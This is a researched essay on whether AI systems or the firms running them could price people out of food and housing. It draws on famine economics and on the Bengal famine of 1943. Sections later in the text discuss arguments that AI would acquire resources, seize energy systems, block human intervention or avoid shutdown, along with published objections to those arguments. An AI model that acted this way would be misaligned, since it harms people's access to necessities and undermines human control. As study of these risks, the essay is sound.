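# Scenarios in which AI takes up economic resources and people lose access to food and housing

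## What the scenario claims and what would have to be true

Some economists and AI safety researchers describe a future in which the economy is very rich but ordinary people cannot afford food or a home. In this scenario, AI systems, or the firms that run them, use so much land, energy and raw material that most people are priced out of them. The worry goes back to Thomas Malthus's work on land and population from around 1800. In 2017, Korinek and Stiglitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that a "Malthusian destiny" might follow super-human machine intelligence.

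*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published statement of the scenario. It uses the term "absolute disempowerment" for a state in which people struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy looks wealthy. This could happen without an AI revolt. The paper argues more broadly that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human work. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that do not.

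They give three routes to absolute disempowerment:

- Necessities (the food, shelter and energy a person needs to live) become unaffordable. AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and the prices of these inputs rise even while total output grows.
- Supply chains stop serving people. As human customers account for an ever smaller share of spending, producers turn to more profitable AI-related business and let go of infrastructure that human survival depends on.
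- People lose any part in economic decisions, because markets move too fast and grow too complex for them to join in or to regulate.

The scenario depends mostly on rising prices, because the other routes explain hunger less well. The supply-chain route relies on a fall in people's share of spending, but a falling share need not mean a falling amount. If an economy grows tenfold while people's share of spending drops from 70 to 14 per cent, people spend twice as much as before, and a baker has no reason to stop baking for them. Supply would fail where people's spending shrank in absolute terms, especially in services with high fixed costs, such as a rural power grid, which cannot run for a handful of customers. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost control of economic decisions to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".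 People could therefore lose their say and still be fed. The loss matters here mainly because they could not then reverse a rise in food prices or reopen a closed supply line.

### Four meanings of "hoarding"

A common shorthand for the scenario is that AI will hoard resources. The word can stand for four quite different acts.

- Withholding is hoarding in the strict sense: an owner holds a resource without using it, so that others cannot have it. A company that buys building plots and leaves them empty until prices rise is withholding.
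- Absorbing means using up or occupying resources to run, maintain and multiply AI systems. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine farmland disappearing under solar panels because the panels earn more than crops.
- Outbidding means obtaining a resource lawfully by paying more than other would-be users can. A data centre developer offers a farmer three times what any neighbour could pay for a field, and the farmer sells.
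- Seizing means taking a resource in disregard of the owner's rights. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a fictional scenario in which AIs throttle battery production, block human intervention and take control of energy systems.

Absorbing and outbidding require only that firms seek profit. A firm that sells AI services buys land and power as long as each extra server earns more than it costs, and landowners sell willingly at the price it offers. An owner might also withhold a resource for ordinary business reasons, such as expecting to sell it later at a gain or wanting to keep a competitor out. An owner who withholds it forever without expecting to gain must have some other motive, which an AI with its own aims might have. Seizing resources requires either such an AI or people who control AI systems and ignore the law. The AI's aims can be modest. In the energy scenario, it is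 only trying to make the grid efficient.

In the route through prices, AI outbids people for a resource and then absorbs it. Andrew Critch told a similar story in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Competing firms automate their management and then their engineering, trade more and more with each other, and gradually deplete arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Competitive pressure to produce drives the process, and it hardly matters which firm takes which step. Oxygen doesn't fit the route through prices, because it has no owner and no price. Nobody can outbid anybody for it, and an income doesn't protect a person if it runs out. Land, energy and most building materials do have owners and prices, so access to them depends on who can pay.

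### Rent, wages and the price of land

A fixed input (economists say "non-reproducible factor") is something production needs but investment cannot increase. Land is the standard example, since investment can produce more tractors but not more land. Income from owning a fixed input is called rent. This differs from a tenant's housing rent, which pays for the building as well as the land under it.

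Rent can rise and wages can fall even as the harvest grows. Suppose one worker harvests 10 sacks of grain a year from a field, two workers harvest 16 and three harvest 19. The extra output from one more worker is that worker's marginal product, which is 6 sacks for the second and 3 for the third. In a competitive market this sets the pay of every worker of the same kind, because a landowner will not pay a worker more than the worker adds, and a rival landowner will hire away anyone who earns less. With two workers, each earns 6 sacks and the landowner keeps 4 as rent. With three, each earns 3 and the landowner keeps 10.

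If a person needs 4 sacks a year to live, then 4 sacks is the subsistence wage, the lowest wage that buys a worker's necessities. If all three workers are people, the arrangement cannot last because, as Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains, workers starve, the labour supply shrinks and pay climbs back to subsistence. A talk titled *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes the Malthusian age this way, with land as the most important factor of production and the marginal worker earning barely enough to live on.

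If a machine takes the third place, wages no longer have a floor. Suppose the power to run it costs the equivalent of one sack. At a wage of 3 sacks, its owner profits and keeps it running, so the two people on the field go on earning less than they need. Epoch AI extends this example to artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning an AI that can do every job a person can. Land that could grow food can also hold computers, so a large enough population of AGIs could bid up the price of land until a person's work no longer buys enough to eat. Epoch AI acknowledges that this scenario "may seem very speculative". The field example also leaves out better seeds and tools, which raise everyone's marginal product. Such improvements are how wages escaped the Malthusian pattern after the Industrial Revolution.

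### Five conditions

The lawful version of the scenario, in which every resource changes hands by purchase, comes down to an argument with five conditions. People lose access to necessities, meaning the ability to obtain them by whatever lawful means, if all of these hold:

1. Command of spending: AI systems or the firms running them command a large and growing share of spending.
2. Shared fixed inputs: what they buy uses the same fixed inputs as food and housing.
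3. Low wages: wages fall below the cost of necessities.
4. Insufficient asset income: what people earn from savings, shares, land and other property does not fill the gap.
5. No public correction: governments and publics do not correct the outcome.

Take away any one and the conclusion no longer follows, because each condition shuts off a different way of staying fed and housed.

In rich economies, AI systems and the firms running them are far from commanding spending. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of US output, and payments for labour at around 60 per cent for over a century. While people hold most of the money and spend it on what they want, landowners' best customers are farmers and builders. The condition includes "or the firms running them" because whether an AI or a firm controls the spending matters little to someone who cannot pay. Growiec, Prettner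 and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, note that gains to foreign owners and gains to an autonomous AI have the same effect on inequality within a country.

But a rich buyer raises the price only of what it buys and of what requires the same inputs. An AI industry could account for most of the world's spending without raising the price of bread if it were built in deserts and ran on power that nobody else wanted. In the field example, the wage stays at 6 sacks if the machine works somewhere else. Growiec and colleagues write that people and AI might come into conflict over energy, land and minerals on a finite planet, and add in a footnote that this conflict would not arise if the AI economy operated entirely in space.

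The wage condition compares workers' pay with the price of food and housing, and AI can change both. Pay can fall because machines do the work more cheaply, or it can stay the same while food and housing become more expensive. Pay can also rise if productivity grows fast enough. Workers whose pay still covers rent and groceries can avoid going hungry even if AI systems hold great wealth.

The argument also fails if income from assets makes up for lost wages. Suppose the two people on the field own it in equal parts. Before the machine came, they took home 12 sacks in wages and 4 in rent. Afterwards they take home 6 in wages and 10 in rent, so their total is still 16. The fall in wages hurts them only if somebody else owns the land. Epoch AI similarly cautions that its forecast concerns wages, not welfare, and that people might live comfortably on investments, government support or charity.

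In the field example, a government could lift both workers to subsistence by taxing 2 of the landowner's 10 sacks. A wealthy economy would almost certainly have the means to do the same, so the condition depends on whether governments would act and whether they still could. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, accepts that AIs may come to control a large part of the economy, but argues that taxes can fund wage supplements or a universal basic income and that humans will keep the vote. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because a state funded by AI profits no longer depends on its citizens' work or taxes and has less reason to listen to them.

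The five conditions are linked, which makes them more likely to hold together. Money that stops going to wages goes to whoever owns the machines, so low wages and the owners' control of spending tend to occur together. Wealthy owners can also buy influence over the laws that would have corrected the outcome. If each condition had an even chance and they were independent, all five would hold about 3 per cent of the time. The links raise that probability by an amount that can't be calculated from the argument alone.

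If AI seized resources, wages, asset income and government intervention would no longer secure people's access to food and housing. High pay is no use if nobody will sell, and an AI with enough power could ignore title deeds and tax laws. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a separate future in which a sufficiently capable AI captures all physical capital. They concede that the redistributive policies they survey would then be irrelevant, because human incomes would be whatever the AI allowed, possibly zero. Evidence about wages or welfare budgets is of very little use in assessing this future, which depends on what AI systems would aim at and whether anyone could stop them.

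### Job loss, inequality and extinction

Losing a job is one step toward losing access to necessities, though accounts of the scenario sometimes treat the two as the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a causal chain in which capable AI becomes widely used, people lose economically viable jobs, and they then cannot afford basic survival needs. The last step requires more than job loss, because a person without wages may have a pension, a house, a relative or a benefit payment, and will go hungry only if all of these fall short. Chin in effect grants this, since much of the proposed remedy is to make sure that people's needs are met after AI has spread.

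Everyone could also have enough to eat despite inequality. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a milder outcome, in which people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power while their share of economic influence shrinks. Growiec and colleagues describe an extreme form, in which an AI economy that respects human property grows alongside the human economy until the human share of the total is close to zero. Inequality among humans may be fairly limited in this case. AI would then control almost all spending, but there might be no hunger.

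Extinction by violence is a separate claim. Chin contrasts gradual loss of control with a sudden kind, in which a single superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones. The lawful scenario involves many actors, and none of them needs to intend harm. Critch and Tsimerman classify their imagined extinctions by intent and count the solar panel story as unintentional. In that story, machines kill some of the humans who revolt, but most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy, within a few years of the world giving up agriculture as an industry.

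## How people lose food or housing when there is enough of it

People can starve even when there is enough food, if they have no legal way to get it. The economist Amartya Sen based a theory of famine on this fact in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He wrote that starvation is "the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat", and that a food shortage is only one possible cause. If he is right, people in the AI scenario could go hungry even if harvests did not shrink, because other buyers can pay more.

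Sen uses the word "entitlement" for the set of goods that a person can lawfully command. The term describes the law as it stands and carries no moral judgement, so a hungry person without money has no entitlement to the bread in a shop window. People command food in roughly four ways, and each can fail while the total supply holds up:

- Growing it. A farmer whose own field floods may have nothing to eat even if every other farm in the region has a good year.
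- Trading for it. Labourers sell their work and weavers sell cloth. They go hungry if nobody buys, or if food prices outrun the price of what they sell.
- Owning it, or owning something to sell. A family can live for a while on stored grain or by selling a cow. In a famine many families sell at once, and the price of cows and land tends to collapse.
- Receiving it. Gifts, inheritances, pensions and unemployment benefits all count. They fail if relatives are poor too, or if the state pays nothing.

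Sen calculates the most food that someone who lives by selling one thing can buy by multiplying the quantity they sell by its price, then dividing by the price of food. A barber who gives 20 haircuts a week at 1 rupee each, and pays 2 rupees for a kilo of rice, can buy 10 kilos. That can fall to 2.5 kilos without any change in the harvest, either because rice goes up to 8 rupees or because he loses three quarters of his customers while rice stays at 2 rupees.

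Whether people can get enough food therefore depends on how they are paid as well as how much. A share-cropper, who farms someone else's land for part of the crop, may be as poor as a hired labourer in an ordinary year. But if the price of rice rises, the share-cropper still has rice to eat, while the labourer's money wages buy less of it.

Housing divides people in a similar way. A family that owns its home outright is like the share-cropper, because it lives in what it owns, while a tenant is like the labourer. If a boom brings well-paid newcomers to a town, rents go up and a tenant on an unchanged wage may have to leave, though the town has as many homes as before. A data centre can also prevent new homes from being built by outbidding a house builder for a plot.

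Sen's approach covers lawful ways of getting food and leaves out looting. It therefore applies to scenarios in which AI takes up resources lawfully, but explains little about those in which resources are seized. Enforcing the law can contribute to starvation. Sen notes that in Bengal in 1943, people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

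Bengal was then a province of British India, with Calcutta as its main city. The official Famine Inquiry Commission counted about 1.5 million deaths from the famine and the epidemics that came with it. Sen argues that the Commission's method gives around 3 million. He calls the disaster a "boom famine" because he traces it to a sharp rise in spending by people other than the victims.

Japan occupied neighbouring Burma in 1942, and the colonial government began more military and civil construction in Bengal than the province had ever seen. It paid for much of this by printing money. Soldiers, builders, factory workers and traders had more money and spent part of it on rice. The government also promised to keep Calcutta's war industries supplied with food. Schemes run by employers and public bodies eventually guaranteed supplies to more than a million employees and their dependants. From March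 1943 the government bought rice for the city in the countryside at market prices, and prices there rose very sharply.

In Calcutta's wholesale market, a maund of rice (about 82 lb) cost 13 to 14 rupees in mid-December 1942 and 37 rupees by late August 1943. Rural wages rose far less. The figures below are local market prices and the wages that a farm and a dairy paid to unskilled men, from records that Sen found in one rural district, Birbhum. The last column divides the wage by the price, taking a seer as 2 lb.

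| Month | Price of rice (rupees per seer) | Day's wage (rupees) | Rice that a day's wage bought (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 5.3 |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| March 1943 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| May 1943 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| August 1943 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| December 1943 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 4.2 |

A pound of rice a day gives an adult man fewer than 2,000 calories, according to economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda's *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010). At the worst point, then, a labourer who found work could feed himself and hardly anyone else, and on days without work he earned nothing. One farm and one dairy are weak evidence for a whole province, but the Commission's rougher figures for all Bengal also show a fall in the amount of grain a rural wage could buy, of about two thirds between 1939–40 and 1942–43.

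Most of the people who became destitute in the Bengal famine of 1943 had to buy their rice. Sen cites a survey of 386 villages in which 1.3 per cent of peasant farmers and share-croppers became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6 per cent of agricultural labourers and 9.6 per cent of fishermen. Fishermen also suffered because the authorities had removed larger boats from much of the delta so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them. In five badly hit villages in Faridpur district, 40 per cent of labouring families disappeared during 1943, compared with 6 per cent of peasant and share-cropping families.

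The loss also spread from group to group. As villagers ran out of money, they stopped buying fish, milk and haircuts, and the people who sold these became poor too. By the summer of 1943, the price of a haircut in Birbhum bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941. A village barber had no richer buyers to turn to, unlike the producers in the supply-chain route that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

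People holding back rice made the famine worse, though none of them needed to want labourers to die. The price of rice had more than doubled over the previous year, while interest rates in Calcutta were around 7 per cent a year. Anyone who thought the price would keep rising could expect to profit by borrowing money to buy rice and store it. Farmers and traders sold much less than usual after the winter harvest of 1942–43, and frightened households bought extra.

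The Bengali labourer's situation in mid-1943 met all five conditions set out earlier, with a war economy in place of AI. Other buyers accounted for a growing share of spending, and they wanted the same rice he did. His wage no longer covered his necessities. He had no land or savings to fall back on, and public relief in the countryside came too late and was too small.

### Was Bengal short of rice?

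Sen's interpretation depends on the food supply having been close to normal. He estimates that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and 13 per cent above that of 1941, a year without famine. After adjusting for wheat, population growth and imports that arrived late in the year, he still puts food per head in 1943 nearly 7 per cent above its 1941 level.

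The historian Mark Tauger disputes the harvest figures. In a 2011 exchange with Sen in *The New York Review of Books*, he argued that they were mainly forecasts, made before anyone could know how much rice brown spot, a fungal disease, had destroyed. Rice research stations in two districts recorded an exceptionally severe outbreak in late 1942, and the weather favoured its spread across the province. In Tauger's view, prices rose in 1943 because the crop had failed.

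Sen replied that two research stations cannot represent a province of 27 districts. He had used the Commission's corrected figures as well as the original forecasts. The Commission knew about the storms and the disease when it reported in 1945, and it still judged the shortfall in the main crop to be less serious than the one that affected 1941. Sen also cited a later statistical study by George Blyn, which found a higher yield per acre in 1942–43 than in 1940–41.

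This reply does not fully answer one of Tauger's points. The Commission's corrections changed the estimated area under rice, but he says they left the estimated yield per acre unchanged, and disease would reduce the yield. Sen quotes the Commission's description of its method, in which officials took a "normal" yield and judged what proportion of it the year had produced. Such a judgment is much weaker evidence than a measured harvest. But Tauger cannot say how much rice the whole province lost either.

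Peter Bowbrick raises a different objection in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, first published in 1986. He argues that no group of people could eat enough extra rice to make millions of others starve. In a 2026 article, he maintains that the supply of rice fell steeply. Hoarding could in principle answer his objection, because people can store more rice than they can eat. But Ó Gráda reports that an official search for hoards found only about 100,000 tons in large stocks, against a normal annual harvest of around 9 million tons. Smaller household stocks could have added to this, though nobody knows by how much.

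Ó Gráda also stresses that even a normal harvest barely fed the province. In February 1943, a provincial minister estimated the new crop at 6.9 million tons and the province's need at 9.3 million. In a later book, quoted in the blog post *the causes of bengal famine* (2015), Ó Gráda mainly blames a lack of political will to divert food from the war effort, and blames speculation less.

If the harvest did fail badly, Bengal is a poor example of famine without shortage, but it still shows how purchasing power determines who goes without food. A shortage alone cannot explain why labourers and fishermen became destitute at several times the rate of peasants, while factory workers in Calcutta ate subsidised rice throughout.

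### Maize for cars

Bowbrick's objection is weaker when the new demand comes from machines, because appetite limits how much rice a person eats but not how much fuel an owner buys for an engine. Maize ethanol is the closest existing example of fuel for machines competing with food. A US law of 2005 required fuel suppliers to blend a rising volume of renewable fuel into petrol, reaching 7.5 billion gallons a year by 2012, and later rules raised the requirement. Most of this fuel was maize ethanol. By the early 2010s, ethanol plants took about two fifths of the American maize crop, though part of that returned to farms as animal feed.

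Droughts, oil prices and growing incomes in Asia also affect food prices, so a before-and-after comparison of prices would not isolate the effect of ethanol. In *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker (2010) used weather to measure how consumers and farmers respond to the price of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, counted together in calories. A bad growing season cuts the harvest without changing how much people want to eat, so the change in consumption as prices rise shows how sensitive demand is to price. Poor harvests also run down stocks and raise the price that farmers expect next year, so the amount they then produce shows how sensitive supply is.

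Neither demand nor supply responds much to price. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, a 2012 draft by Berry, Roberts and Schlenker that extends the method, estimates the demand response at −0.05 and the supply response at 0.11. A 10 per cent rise in price therefore cuts consumption by 0.5 per cent and increases production by 1.1 per cent, which together free 1.6 per cent of the world's staple calories for other uses. If fuel for cars takes 5 per cent, the price has to rise by about 31 per cent (5 ÷ 1.6 × 10) to free enough grain, close to the 30 per cent that both papers predict.

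The estimate falls to 20 per cent if a third of the calories go back into livestock feed, and Roberts and Schlenker's 2013 journal version gives this lower figure. The lower figure is more realistic because distilleries sell their leftover grain to farmers. Both figures are calculated from measured responses, and nobody observed the price rise directly. The effect might be smaller over decades, because farmers could respond more strongly than they do from one season to the next by clearing land or improving their seed.

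With the same responses, a 30 per cent price rise increases production by about 3.3 per cent and reduces consumption by about 1.5 per cent. Most of the ethanol therefore comes from extra grain, and roughly a third comes from grain that people or animals would otherwise have eaten. The average fall in consumption is too small to be a famine, but the loss is unlikely to be spread evenly. A family that spends half its income on staple grain would need another 15 per cent of its income to buy the same amount, while a well-off family might hardly notice.

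Unlike in the AI scenario, the government created the demand for ethanol. Fuel companies had to buy it even when it wasn't profitable, and Congress could repeal the rule. An AI firm buys land and electricity only when doing so is profitable, which protects people only if AI earns little from each acre or kilowatt-hour. If it earns a lot, the firm can keep buying at prices many people can't afford.

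In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo applied the biofuel case to advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that in an astronomically rich economy, even a tiny share of income would be a fortune. Pueyo replied that this might not be true if growth happens mostly in the virtual economy while food stays scarce and other uses compete for the same resources. The prices of essentials would then rise, and a tiny share of income would buy very little. He thought most people might not even survive.

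Pueyo mentions biofuels only in a parenthesis, as a contributor to recent famines, and gives no figures. The ethanol estimates support the direction of his argument more than its scale. Diverting 5 per cent of staple calories to ethanol raised prices by a fifth to a third. By simple proportion, diverting 16 per cent would double them, but that extrapolates far beyond the conditions that were measured. The ethanol estimates also provide no evidence about how much land AI would take or whether it would be farmland.

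### When work no longer pays for feed

Before tractors and lorries, farmers used a good deal of land to grow oats and hay for working animals. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the mid-1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

Horses were in a similar position to the third worker in the field, with feed as their subsistence wage. Suppose a horse earns its owner 1 dollar a day hauling goods and eats 40 cents' worth of oats and hay, so the owner keeps it. Then lorries bring the price of the same haulage down to 30 cents. The horse is as strong as before and could still find work at the new price, but its owner now loses 10 cents a day on it. When horses' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them alive, owners sold many for slaughter and bred fewer replacements.

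The comparison between people and horses predates the lorry. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler, writing as Cellarius, predicted that man would one day be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Pueyo recounts the prediction in a chronology of ideas about AI.

The comparison with horses is fair for wages, but not for the other things that keep people alive. Horses owned nothing, so if tractors made a farm more valuable, the farmer got the gain. A person may own a house, a pension or a share in land whose price is rising. Horses also belonged to people who could decide to stop feeding them. Unlike horses, people can vote, strike, go to court or riot over food prices, and they have done all of these when they were hungry or expected to be.

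People can vote to give themselves what Sen calls an entitlement. An unemployment benefit, for example, lets a person get food without selling anything. Sen argues that social security, rather than high average wealth, protects rich countries from famine. He wrote that without it, unemployment in Britain and America around 1980 would have caused widespread starvation.

Calcutta is a harsher example. Its protected workers lived in the same city as starving migrants from the countryside, and the price of rice was ruinous for anyone who had to pay it. The government guaranteed food to munitions workers but not to most rural labourers. India's 1883 Famine Code obliged officials to organise work programmes and relief, but the authorities never declared a famine. The governor of Bengal said he did not have enough food to supply the rations the code prescribed. In London, the war cabinet concluded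 over the summer of 1943 that hoarding was the real problem, so it offered token shipments and in September decided against diverting ships to carry grain.

Money alone would therefore not have been enough. Relief wages help a labourer buy rice, but they also raise the price for other buyers if no more rice reaches the market. Sen also argues that ending a famine, whatever its cause, requires a large public stock of food.

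Whether a government provides relief seems to depend partly on whether others can embarrass it or remove it. Sen has argued that famines are unlikely in democracies with a free press. Besley and Burgess, cited by Ó Gráda, found that in Indian states after independence, wider newspaper circulation and stronger electoral accountability led to more generous disaster relief. Bengal had an elected assembly during the famine of 1943, but also wartime censorship. When a cyclone devastated Midnapur district in October 1942, the news took nearly a fortnight to reach a senior minister in Bengal's own government, and the public did not learn the full extent of the damage until January.

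## Whether AI systems would hoard resources and could own them

In Bengal, the spending that priced labourers out of rice came from a wartime government and the people it paid. In the AI scenario, it comes from AI systems or the firms that run them. The first of the five conditions is that these systems or firms command a large and growing share of all spending. This could happen because AI systems gather resources for their own aims, or because firms find it profitable to gather resources for them. The argument that AI systems would gather resources for their own aims is nearly twenty years old, and it applies even to an AI that nobody designed to make money.

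### Why almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. He claims that a sufficiently capable robot of this kind would try to acquire resources whatever the cost to others, unless its designers took great care. The argument has four premises:

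- The system has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it. It makes no difference how engineers built it.
- Its choices are consistent. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from 2008, Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. A system that could rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies because they waste resources.
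- Resources help. Almost every goal takes space, time, energy and matter, and more of them usually brings a better result.
- The goal gives no weight to anyone else. A score that counts only chess victories does not go down when the robot steals.

Omohundro calls the resulting behaviour a "drive", a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explains that the chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, though it might also trade. It gains by acting early, partly because it can then stop others from using what it has taken. Keeping a resource from others would be hoarding in the strict sense, but the argument for it is weaker, since it helps the robot only if they might use the resource against the robot or compete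 for it later.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. The world is divided into regions, and the agent adds up a score for the final state of each. Some regions don't affect its score. For a chess robot, a forest might be one of these. But resources from one region can be useful in another. Suppose the agent can clear the forest for solar panels, which eventually produce more energy than they take to build. A plan that includes clearing the forest then scores at least as well as the same plan without it, and better if the agent has any use for the surplus energy. Even if the agent places some value on the forest, it may still clear it because the surplus may be worth more to it elsewhere. In this model, agents trade with others only as long as they gain more by trade than by force.

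### Objections to the argument

Many goals require only a limited amount of resources. A robot that has to win one tournament, for example, has no use for a second power station. In the economist Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), an AI takes everything only if the last unit of resources in the world would still help it. Gans uses Bostrom's example of an AI that makes paperclips. Paperclips need metal, so the AI has no use for farmland until it finds a way to make them from other materials.

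Bostrom replies that an AI with a limited goal might still go on using resources. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely sure it had counted correctly, so it might keep recounting. But this assumes that the AI's goal includes no penalty for using resources. With even a small penalty, it will stop when the penalty for another recount outweighs the benefit.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Utrecht University's project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a program's goal has meaning only within the options its designers defined. A chess program searches through chess moves, and robbing a bank is not one, so extra computing power would never lead it to rob a bank. This is a good objection for chess programs but a much weaker one for AI agents that browse the web, write software and spend money, because their options include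 buying things and breaking into computers.

Acquiring resources can also leave an AI system worse off, because it takes time and may provoke a response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the exact condition under which having more is never worse: the old options must stay available, keep their value and require nothing extra. A robot with ten computers is then no worse off than a robot with one, because it can always choose to use just one. But if the robot steals a computer, the police will come, and it may win fewer games than if it had stolen nothing. An agent with little power therefore has good reason to buy what it needs, and force becomes more attractive as the agent becomes harder to stop.

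In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power would be useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to predict catastrophe. He argues that one would also have to show that AI systems will pursue power, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

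Thorstad examines the best-known attempt to prove that AI systems would seek power, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, they count the ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Suppose an agent can either be shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room that leads to three. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes, three quarters put the highest reward on an outcome reached through the room. So for most ways of assigning rewards, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown and keeping its options open.

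Thorstad replies with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which has a very large number of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and no exit. Most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, by the same counting method. So either it is easy to make dangerous AI harmless, or counting outcomes is little help in predicting what an AI will do. The second seems more likely, since training doesn't set an AI's goals at random.

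In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a weaker version of the claim. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but proves that ranking an agent's options by how much power they give sometimes requires knowing its goals. A gold mine and a newspaper both bring power, and which brings more depends on what the owner wants to do. The prediction that an agent will seek power works better for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with control of everything.

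An AI could also have goals that lead it to defer to people. Gans discusses a model in which an AI lets its user keep control of the off-switch because the user sometimes knows something the AI doesn't. He notes that this works only if the AI's goal already matches the user's. Thorstad thinks language models make such a match easier because they understand instructions much as people do. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it refused. A sensible answer in a chat is weak evidence about what an agent would do over weeks of unsupervised work, but it does count against the idea that an AI would follow a badly worded goal literally.

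Thorstad's bank example is also less reassuring about the lawful scenario than about a robot takeover. People who would never rob a bank still buy second homes in villages where local families can't afford a home. An AI could object to theft as strongly as Thorstad does and still outbid people for land, unless it also cared about how its purchases affect prices.

### An AI that restrains itself

Gans's model describes a world without property rights, which economists call a "jungle". Everyone has a certain strength, and the strong can take everything from the weak. The AI starts with no strength and no resources, but it can spend resources to become stronger.

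Suppose ten people each hold 10 units of resources. The AI can rob the first person without using any resources, but it must use 6 units to become strong enough to rob each person after that. It gains a net 4 units each time, so it continues until nobody else has anything. If overpowering each of the three strongest people takes 12 units, the AI stops before it reaches them. The first step matters because the AI starts with no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually account for this step by imagining that the AI persuades people to help it or trades services with them.

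He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that becoming powerful requires an AI that specialises in acquiring power. Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI has the same problem as its human owner. If it switches on a specialist that becomes stronger than it is, the specialist will take its resources and use them to gain more power, and no paperclips will be made. A paperclip AI clever enough to foresee this will leave the specialist switched off. It can still use AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power to take anything from it.

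The paperclip AI might try to build a specialist whose goal is to hand over everything it seizes. Gans replies that such a specialist could never be certain its job was finished, so it might keep resources in case it needed more power later. This repeats Bostrom's point about recounting paperclips and has the same weakness.

The assumption that an AI can't become powerful by itself is more doubtful. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if a single AI can learn new skills and keep its original goal, and that his paper can't settle whether this is possible. Current systems don't fit his assumption well, because the same general-purpose model can write software, negotiate and do research. Such a model may not need a separate specialist with a different goal.

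Gans concludes that AIs unable to seize anything would have to get resources through voluntary trade, which could not leave people worse off. But the sales that took rice to Calcutta were mostly voluntary, and they left Bengali labourers worse off. If Gans is right about self-restraint, AIs would not seize resources, but they could still outbid people for them.

### When markets favour machines that make more machines

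Economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes reach a much more pessimistic conclusion without assuming that AI can seize anything. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), firms buy machines and run them on a fixed supply of electricity. Each machine first makes a set number of copies of itself, including its software, then uses the rest of its capacity to make goods for people. People do best when each machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself.

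If a copying error produces a few machines that make 1.1 copies each, and they get as much electricity as the others, their number grows by 10 per cent in every generation. A single such machine would have about a million descendants after 145 generations. Every extra copy also leaves fewer goods for people.

Whether the market stops this depends on how well buyers can read a machine's software. If they can read it perfectly, they can refuse to pay for faulty machines, which copy themselves too much. A firm that owns a faulty machine then earns nothing from the extra copies and has no reason to power it, so faulty machines never take over. If buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines sell at the same price and receive the same electricity. Faulty machines then spread, and the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

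In the case between these, buyers see roughly how many copies a machine made, with some random error. Ely and Szentes prove that people still end up with nothing, however small the error is, because a slightly faulty machine usually looks normal. Suppose the error is never larger than 0.1 copies and is usually close to zero, with larger errors steadily rarer. A machine that makes 1.05 copies then produces a suspicious reading about 12.5 per cent of the time. If buyers destroy all its copies whenever this happens, they more than cancel its 5 per cent advantage. A machine that makes 1.01 copies produces a suspicious reading only 0.5 per cent of the time, which is less than its 1 per cent advantage, so it spreads.

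This result depends on large errors being rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with 1.01 copies would produce a suspicious reading 5 per cent of the time, and strict buyers could contain it. The proof assumes that the likelihood of an error falls smoothly to zero as errors approach the limit. That may be reasonable, but it needs evidence about real monitoring.

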